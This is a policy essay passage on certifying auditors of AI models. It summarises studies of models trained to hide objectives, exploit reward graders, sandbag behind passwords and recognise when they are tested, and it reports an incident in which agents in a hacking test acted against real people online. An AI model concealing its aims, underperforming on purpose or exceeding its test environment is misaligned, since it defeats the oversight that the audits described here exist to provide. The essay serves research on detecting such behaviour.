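An audit can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the ability is missing. If an auditor gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the model has the ability, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model lacks it or that the auditor asked badly. Auditors call bringing out a model's best performance elicitation, and a negative result is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Brundage and colleagues therefore word their sample conclusion for level 1 narrowly, saying that in three weeks, using only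 questions, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack.

Claims about alignment, meaning a model's tendencies and aims, are harder to check. An auditor can list dangerous abilities and test for each one, but a hidden aim could be almost anything. Companies also keep adjusting their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

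### One hidden objective, four teams

Researchers test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective by training a model to have one. The best-known blind exercise so far is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). In one common form of training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the scores shape how the model behaves. The researchers taught their model about flaws in such graders and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then did whatever it had been taught the graders would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

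Four teams investigated the model for up to three days without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked revealing behaviour from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can interpret.

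This suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so a difference in skill could also explain the result. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because a team that already knows the answer can't be tested on it again. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times without remembering what they found before.

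### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some copies learned from conversations that displayed the behaviour, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. This gave four versions of each behaviour.

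The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
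|---|---|
| Plain text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's own guesses at what a user would write, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

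The three best tools need only black-box access, which complicates the lesson from Marks and colleagues. These tools worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent only had to read the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it used the techniques badly or not at all. It never tried plain-text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

Tools that read a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The tools could also mislead the agent, because changing the activations to make a model more honest often led it to admit to faults it did not have.

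Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. With sparse autoencoders, it discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without them. The same tool pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Besides access, an auditor needs the skill to turn a clue into a specific suspicion and test it.

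The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent of the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor's success rate therefore means little without a description of the models audited.

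The scoring was generous, since the agent could succeed with one right answer and nine wrong ones. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026, and a stronger one would probably find more. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of narrow training leaves traces, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

### A game the auditors lost

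False accusations could do serious damage in an international audit, and an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted them. The exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether auditors could recognize sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on some tests, which the red team could prove because a password restored their full performance. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd behaviors that made them look suspicious.

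A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to examine the models by questioning them and reading their activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. If it had declared every model honest, it would have got three right. Given another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

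Retraining was still the most useful method. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a better score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back.

To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 percent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50 percent confident that any honest model was. It also had to present its evidence clearly enough to satisfy a referee. That last requirement would matter a great deal between states, because a government is unlikely to act on a correct finding that the auditor cannot explain.

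The evidence is thin because it comes from one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. The red team was also trying to fool the auditors, so the exercise is a better guide to catching a dishonest developer than to finding an accidental flaw.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves well only during tests must be able to tell when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test conversations from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then. Taylor and colleagues report that leading models can also act differently when they are being evaluated.

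An auditor can therefore describe a model's behaviour in tests accurately and still be wrong about how it behaves with ordinary users. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, institutes from several countries recommend realistic tasks, partly so that models are less likely to detect a simulation. Auditors are also harder to compare, because two equally skilled people could reach different conclusions about the same model if one person's questions looked more like a test.

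### Joint tests by government institutes

Those institutes belong to a network set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor Russia takes part. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The network has published three joint exercises.

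| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests; cybersecurity | AI agents: fraud, leaks of private information, cybersecurity |
| Main models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two anonymous models in each of two parts |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9, in the tests on fraud and leaks |

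The first exercise showed that competent institutes can easily get different results from the same test. American, British and Singaporean experts gave the same model the same school-level maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the model's scores as 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. The experts compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the text and to their limits on answer length. After corrections, the score in the Singaporean test rose to 96.2 percent.

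In a reading test, the institutes got different scores because they made different but reasonable choices. The American institute let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the United Kingdom used basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. If a treaty had restricted every model scoring above 80, only the American auditors would have reported a violation. The institutes discussed describing their methods before testing and reporting a range of scores, which would at least make such a dispute easier to understand.

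In February 2025 the institutes compared automated grading with human judgement. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and an AI model graded the answers. The grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human experts who checked them found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The human reviewers were not entirely consistent either, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).

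The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Two AI judges assessed whether the agents behaved safely in the tasks on fraud and leaks. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. In most languages the judges were too lenient. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the true disagreement rates may be higher because the reviewers could consult the judges' verdicts.

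In the cybersecurity tests, agents ran into faults in the auditors' test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have caused some of the low scores.

Nobody had planted a defect in these models, so the exercises could show whether institutes agreed but not whether they would find a hidden flaw. As with the xenon laboratories, agreement does not prove that the results are correct.

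The exercises also show little about what each institute can do alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them, though both analysed results and Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise. The United States did not take part in that exercise. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise.

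The network has since turned to written guidance. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose an existing test, bring out a model's abilities, record every change and check for errors. It also recommends comparing automated grades with human grades on a representative sample.

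The document's advice is useful for new evaluators and addresses faults that the joint exercises exposed. But it leaves out testing how a model tends to behave, trying to break its safeguards, and interpreting results, so it covers little of what an alignment auditor does.

### What formal qualifications certify

Several formal standards and laws apply or could apply to auditors. The table shows what each covers and what it leaves open.

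| Route | Applies to | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organizations that certify companies' AI management systems | Whether their auditors can find a flaw in a model |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organizations that run proficiency tests | What a test for AI auditors should contain |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Organizations that certify people | Which skills an AI auditor must show |
| EU AI Act | Experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate models | How to test those experts' skill |
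| AEF-1 | The conditions of a particular evaluation | Whether the evaluators did it well |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the standard written most specifically for AI auditors, but it covers audits of management systems, which are a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. A company could have an excellent management system and still release a model with a hidden objective. The general standards for proficiency tests and for certifying people are more flexible. An organization could use them for AI auditors now, but it would first have to produce suitable test models and agree on how to score the answers.

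The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can fine a company that refuses. The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI companies, but the law does not require them to pass a practical test. The Commission's AI Office has some experience, as it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

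AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, including adequate access, enough time and resources, and freedom for evaluators to choose their methods. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds that AI companies should not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them, or make payment depend on the findings. These protections are sensible, but even a completely independent evaluator can miss a hidden objective.

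Independence requirements also limit who can audit, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. This compromise is reasonable because the profession is small. An international team would also have to consider its members' ties to governments.

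The same paper contains the most developed proposal for qualifying auditors, an accreditation programme with several tiers and extra certificates for specialities. A separate "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, could withdraw accreditation from those who perform badly. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded a nonprofit institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute mainly aims to make auditing possible, not to become the auditor.

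As of late 2026, no organization appears to certify international auditors of model alignment. The institutes in the network have mandates from their own governments, and the joint exercises did not grade them. A government choosing between two auditors today could compare their staff, independence and published work, but not their scores on a common test.

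## Applying certification and proficiency tests to AI auditors

A common test would let governments compare AI auditors by their results. Much of the Secretariat's method for testing stations and laboratories could be adapted for this. Some of it would be easier with AI, because organizers can copy a test model exactly and it doesn't decay in transit as radioactive samples do. The hardest part is deciding what an auditor should have to find, since there is no agreed, measurable definition of an aligned model.

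### Requirements before certificates

The signatory states agreed on the requirements for stations before the Secretariat certified any, so a host whose station failed could not complain that somebody had invented the standard to embarrass it. AI auditors need similar protection from governments that dislike their findings.

The AI counterpart would be a published document specifying the kinds of defects an auditor must be able to find and the access, time and error rates allowed. For example, it might require a laboratory with access to a model's weights to find 80 percent of planted defects in two weeks, while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of clean models.

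Such a document needs agreed terms for describing an auditor's access to a model. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, found that evaluators' access varies enormously between companies and countries, and that there is no agreed vocabulary for it. Without one, a laboratory could qualify using full access to a model's weights and then audit real models only through a chat window.

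Publishing the requirements could help developers train models to pass. The radionuclide laboratories' tests offer a partial solution, since the laboratories know the scoring rules but not what is in the sample. In an article that UK AISI summarizes, Canada's AI safety institute similarly recommends that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive test data and attack techniques. A dishonest developer could still read the list of defects and hide something that isn't on it. Each round should therefore include a separately scored defect from outside the list.

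### Tools, laboratories and people

The Secretariat certifies instruments separately from the laboratories and people who use them, because an analyst can misread good data. AI auditors also misread good data. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues planted made a model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri, a testing program, produced summaries that described this directly, but the AI agent reading them mistook it for flattery. Tests should check separately whether a tool's output contains the evidence and whether the auditor draws the right conclusion from it.

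Auditing tools, like detectors, also work better on some targets than on others. With Petri's results, the agent recognized models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. A single average would not show this difference, so a tool's certificate should list the behaviours it is good at finding.

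A laboratory's certificate would cover its secure computers, procedures and independence. Certification could probably start from the ISO 17025 standard, as it does for the radionuclide laboratories.

This division is hard to apply when an AI agent does most of the audit, because the agent is both the instrument and the analyst. The sensible response is to certify a particular agent, its tools and its supervisors together, and to review the certificate when any of them changes significantly. The supervisors should also take their own test. An organizer could give them an agent's report containing a convincing false lead and see whether they notice it.

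### Records that nobody can quietly change

Stations sign their data because the host country could otherwise alter the data on the way to Vienna. In an AI audit, both sides could cheat. A company could show the auditors a safer model than the one it sells, and an auditor could edit a transcript to strengthen a finding.

In an AI audit, the counterpart of a station's signature could start with a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if even one weight changes. The company and the auditors would compute the hash together and sign it. The auditors' software would then sign each question and answer as it records them in a log. The company could safely publish the hash because it doesn't reveal the weights. Anyone could then check whether two laboratories had examined the same model, and a second laboratory could repeat the questions from the log.

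Auditors lack a reliable way to tell which model a company's servers are running for its customers. A company could also put a filter in front of the audited model, much as a host could connect a signal generator in place of a seismometer. The log would then be an authentic record of filtered answers. Tamper-resistant hardware that reports which weights it has loaded would help with the first problem. Until it is widely available, auditors could ask some of their questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers. They would have to compare many, because models often answer the same question differently each time, and they might still miss a small substitution.

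### Samples with a known answer

The organizer of a proficiency test must know the correct answer. In a test for AI auditors, the organizer must show that the planted defect is present and that the clean model has no defects.

Researchers already have decent methods for checking that a defect is present. Taylor and colleagues required each model that hid its abilities to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given the password, and the difference had to be statistically significant. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour and compared the results with those of the original model.

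Showing that a model is clean is harder. Taylor and colleagues allowed their honest models to score at most five points below the originals. This limit rules out serious hidden underperformance on those tests but no other kind of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an auditor could report a real problem that nobody had planted. If the original model behaves the same way, the organizer should accept the finding as real and leave it out of the score, because counting it as a false alarm would be unfair.

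The organizer can also be wrong, as the xenon laboratories found when their results split into two groups 30 percent apart. At least two institutes should therefore verify each test model independently before the auditors receive it. The Secretariat accepts a similar check on its own work. *Results of the Automated and Interactive Radionuclide Reports comparison* describes a September 2024 experiment in which the Secretariat compared its data centre's reports with baseline reports from national centres.

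A good score is weak evidence that an auditor would find a defect that arose by accident, which is probably harder to spot than a planted one. A bad score is more informative, because a laboratory that misses planted defects is unlikely to do better on accidental ones. The test would therefore be most useful at first for excluding weak auditors. Each round would need new models, because any laboratory can practise on the ones Sheshadri and colleagues have published.

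### Three models, one of them clean

Suppose an organizer trains three versions of one openly available model. Model A inserts a security flaw into code when the user mentions working for a government. Model B performs below its ability on biology questions unless the prompt contains a password. Model C has no planted defect but overuses double negatives, a harmless quirk like those Taylor and colleagues' red team used to mislead auditors.

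An audit laboratory receives all three models, with their weights, and has two weeks to audit them. It isn't told how many are defective. For each model, it reports the probability of a planted defect, describes any defect it finds, and supplies evidence with instructions for reproducing it. A second laboratory then follows the instructions 20 times on a fresh copy and 20 times on the original model. It confirms a finding if the behaviour appears in at least 15 trials on the copy and no more than two on the original. The table shows one possible result.

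| Model | Reported probability of a defect | Reported finding | Trials showing it: copy / original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weakens code for governments | 95% | The correct defect | 18 / 0 | Found |
| B: hides biology knowledge | 30% | None | Nothing to repeat | Missed |
| C: no planted defect | 60% | Fails easy maths questions on purpose | 3 / 2 | False alarm |

One way to grade the probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the truth, where a defect counts as 1 and no defect as 0:

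((0.95 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.60 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.28

A perfect Brier score is 0. A laboratory that did no work and answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25, slightly better than this laboratory did. Yet this laboratory found a serious defect and proved it. The organizer should therefore publish misses, false alarms and reproducibility separately, and use the Brier score only to judge whether the laboratory's confidence in its answers is appropriate.

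The second laboratory would have stopped the false accusation against Model C before it reached a government. It would not have helped with Model B, because the first laboratory had no finding for it to repeat. This is a good reason to penalize misses more heavily than false alarms, as Gohla and colleagues do in the xenon tests. The second laboratory should use different tools where possible, since two laboratories with the same faulty tool could confirm each other's mistake.

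A round with three models and two planted defects is far too small to certify a laboratory. A laboratory that finds only 80 percent of planted defects still has a 64 percent chance of finding both. For the organizer to be 95 percent confident that a laboratory's true detection rate is above 80 percent, the laboratory would have to find 14 defects in a row (0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04), which would take seven years at one round a year. Organizers would need larger rounds, with defects planted in several ways.

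### When a new model generation arrives

If a developer releases a new generation of models a few months after the laboratory earns its certificate, somebody has to decide whether the certificate still holds. In Vienna, the engineering section submits a case to a Configuration Management Board, which decides whether a station needs revalidation (Molero Alonso, Starovoyt and colleagues, *Revalidation Process for International Monitoring System Waveform Technologies Stations*, 2023). After the work, the engineers report on matters such as noise, calibration and data security, and the Certification Group reviews the report, so the people who changed the station don't decide whether the change matters.

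An AI scheme could have a similar board, independent of developers and auditors. The board couldn't order a full test after every update, because companies adjust their models constantly, but a short comparison would show when a full test is needed. The organizer would plant the same 20 defects in the old and new generations by the same methods, and the laboratory's AI agent would audit both sets without carrying anything over between audits. If the agent found 16 defects in the old generation and 9 in the new, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The board would then suspend the certificate for the new generation, leave it valid for the old one, and require revalidation with new samples once the laboratory had improved its methods.

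The board should also order this comparison when a laboratory's tools stop working on a new kind of model, or after an incident that the laboratory should have predicted with its methods. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, in which auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

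To run the comparison, the organizer must train defects into the newest models, but the companies that make the strongest ones don't release the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models, whose weights are public. Companies could plant the defects themselves under supervision, but they would then know what the auditors were meant to find, and they could also refuse to take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

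If every step of requalification needed people, the next generation of models could arrive before a laboratory had requalified for the current one. But organizers can automate much of the planting, and an AI agent can audit hundreds of copies at once. The human supervisors could requalify less often, since the ability to judge evidence probably goes out of date more slowly than the tools do.

### Checks between tests

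A laboratory that does well on a test may work less carefully afterwards, so the Secretariat also relies on visits and routine filters. According to Nizamska and colleagues, a laboratory that fails a proficiency test can drop out of the random selection for these filters.

For AI auditors, the organizer could choose a few finished audits at random and have a second laboratory repeat them. It could also hide a model with a planted defect among a laboratory's ordinary audits. This would be easier than hiding a prepared filter among real ones, because a test model can't be mistaken for fallout from a real explosion. But a company would have to lend its name to the supposed audit, and every company whose audit was repeated would have to give a second team access. The contracts would have to include both conditions from the start.

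Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated an honest organization whose reports varied only by chance. Each check wrongly flagged it about 5 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm over four checks was between 16.5 and 19.5 percent. This is close to the roughly 19 percent expected from four independent checks (1 − 0.95⁴).

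The standard correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks, so each of the four would use a threshold of 1.25 percent. In the simulation, this kept the total error rate at or below 6.5 percent, but a stricter threshold misses more real faults. It may be better to take a second look after one bad result and withdraw a certificate only if the result is confirmed.

### What should auditors have to find?

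The requirements for stations and laboratories rest on physics. Barium-140 gives off gamma rays of the same energies now as in 1997, so the rules have changed slowly. CTBTO's document on certifying radionuclide laboratories was in its fourth revision in January 2002, and the version that Rozmaric and colleagues cite in 2025 is the tenth, a rate of about one revision every four years.

An aligned model is roughly one whose aims and behaviour are what people intend, but people disagree about what they want, and no instrument measures alignment. Models and audit methods also change within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI has advanced faster than several practices for managing its risks. The institute hopes to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements.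 One of the most experienced institutes in the field is therefore still some way from specifications like those the test-ban experts drew up in April 1997.

This objection is decisive against certifying models as aligned, but it is weaker against certifying auditors. A radionuclide laboratory reports which nuclides are on a filter and leaves governments to judge what they mean. An AI auditor could likewise report how a model behaves under certain conditions, without ruling on whether this breaks an agreement. The scheme would then need only a list of behaviours that organizers can plant in a model and verify.

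Organizers could start with narrow claims.

| What the auditor has to establish | How an organizer could know the answer | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| A model can break into a given test network | The model takes control of it | Could come first |
| A model hides an ability on a given test | A password restores its performance | Soon, for planted cases |
| A model favours one country in policy advice | The organizer trained it to | Soon, for planted cases |
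| A model has no hidden aims at all | No known method | Not in sight |

In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Hacking is a good ability to test first because success is easy to recognize.

The test-ban experts also began with what they could specify and left the calibration of noble gas systems for later, but they knew which gases they wanted to measure. There is no guarantee that a test for hidden aims will follow in the same way, and many researchers worry most about the last claim in the table.

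Narrow certificates could also mislead. A minister who hears that a certified auditor found nothing may conclude that the model is safe, even if the auditor was certified only to test for hacking ability. Each certificate should state the claim, the generation of models and the level of access it covers, and audit reports should repeat these limits next to the finding.

### The test environment needs a certificate too

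A qualified auditor can still get a wrong result from a faulty test. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

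The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Readers can allow for these conditions, which were part of the test, but a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. The result is still strong evidence of a large advance in hacking ability, but weaker evidence that the model could have taken over the network from the intended starting point. Unless GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error could also explain part of the difference between the two models. More skilled auditors might not have avoided this problem, because the fault was in the network.

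A certificate for a test environment would start with a written description of what the model can reach when a run begins. Someone other than the builders would check the real setup against this description, as Sandia's engineers check a station's wiring against the diagrams. The checker would then run agents whose results can be predicted. An agent that has the solution should succeed, which would show that the software works, and an agent without the necessary access should fail. Zero Energy is harder to check this way because its designers deliberately planted no route into it. They could add a temporary route to a copy and see whether a reference agent can use it.

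The test environment must also prevent the model from reaching outside systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise acted on the live internet against real people and organizations. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, reconsidered how it designs tests, and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later.

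This was much like revalidation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes, but the institute apparently approved its own return to work. An international scheme should give that decision to a separate group, as the Secretariat does with stations. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, could supply some of the requirements. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. The guidance is mainly about containment, so the scheme would need separate rules for accuracy.

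Environments also go out of date without breaking. The institute built Zero Energy after a model first beat one of its easier networks in April 2026, and had expected the new network to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Once every strong model beats the network, it can no longer show which model is the most capable, and its certificate for that purpose should lapse even if the equipment still works. Organizers would need to have a harder network built and checked by then.

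## Applying the field exercises to AI auditors

In a laboratory test, the organizers hand the auditors a model and ask what is wrong with it. In a real dispute, the auditors would first have to find the right model on computers belonging to a government or company with reasons to keep them out. Inspectors rehearse this kind of work in the test-ban exercises. Organizers could copy most features of these exercises for AI auditors now, without a treaty, using invented records and openly available models. Examining a developer's real systems requires the developer's consent, and no exercise can show how a government determined to cheat would behave.

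### What AI proposals take from arms control

Most of the detailed plans for checking compliance with an international AI agreement would send people to data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (visits to a site that another state suspects), and five include tamper-proof cameras.

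The proposals borrow mainly from treaties that have entered into force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes audits, regular reporting and challenge inspections from the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would apply them to large data centres. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites START I, a nuclear arms treaty under which the parties carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Under the draft, states would gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could check that the chips were present and how they were being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adopts two practices of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): tamper-evident cameras, and checks during construction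 that a building has no hidden rooms. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools one by one.

Two proposals draw on the test-ban treaty. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) borrows the treaty's combination of constant monitoring and occasional inspections. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to accuse a country that a great power protects. This goes well beyond the test-ban treaty, which requires a state to request an inspection and 30 votes to approve it, and many governments would probably resist it.

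A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's verification system. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls for an AI counterpart to this preparatory work, with much shorter cycles. It could begin with unofficial exercises. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend pilot programmes, followed by attempts to break the system, before installing equipment on a large scale.

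Most of this work is about chips, not the models that run on them. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists certifying model evaluations as one of three goals, alongside tracking chips and checking that nobody is using them for large-scale training. Rehearsals with an opposing team get much less attention than inspections do. That is a pity, because inspectors could be ready before verification technology is, and they will need practice if an early agreement has to rely on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not yet exist.

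### What could start now

| Feature of the test-ban exercises | AI counterpart | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate inspectors | Surrogate auditors whom governments nominate | Willing governments; official status needs a treaty |
| A team playing the inspected state | People who defend an invented AI laboratory | Volunteers with experience of guarding secrets |
| Managed access | Rules for examining weights, records and staff | Nothing more for invented records; a developer's consent for real ones |
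| Fictional case with planted evidence | Altered models, logs and messages | An openly available model and isolated computers |
| External evaluators | Experts from outside the organizing body | Questions and a pass mark agreed beforehand |
| A draft manual that stays fixed during the exercise | Written rules for audits | Someone to draft it; binding rules need a treaty |
| Faults tracked until corrected | A list of faults, each with a person responsible | An organization that lasts until the next exercise |

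Finding surrogate auditors may be harder than it appears from the table. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A part-time roster like the Secretariat's would help, because engineers could keep their jobs. But an engineer from one AI company could not credibly audit a competitor, so governments would have to draw mainly on universities, public institutes and former employees of AI companies.

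Developers have their own reason to lend people to the inspected state's team. Before a regulator or a rival government made a real request, their security staff would learn which requests they could safely grant.

The AI manual should be short at first. States have been drafting the test-ban manual since 1999, and an AI manual that took even three years to draft would describe models nobody used any more. Twenty pages on requests, refusals, evidence and reporting would be enough for a first exercise. The organizers could keep that version unchanged during the exercise and revise it within a month afterwards.

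### Managed access to a model

Software can limit what AI auditors see, much as an inspected state can limit what a radiation detector shows. The auditors write a test program, the developer checks it line by line, and it runs on the developer's computers, where the model weights are stored. The auditors see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from several organizations. This has an advantage over human inspection because a program can delete what it has read, while an inspector cannot forget a secret training method.

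A fixed program is less useful for finding unexpected faults, because auditors need to see an answer before they can ask a good follow-up question. Baker and colleagues describe options that range from giving auditors a single yes or no to giving them unlimited results, with a fixed amount of information in between. The developer could also admit human auditors who agree to be physically isolated, or an AI agent whose memory it can wipe afterwards. The agent looks the most promising, since AI agents already do much of the questioning in audits. But both sides would have to trust it, because a hidden flaw in the agent could let a guilty developer pass or leak the developer's secrets.

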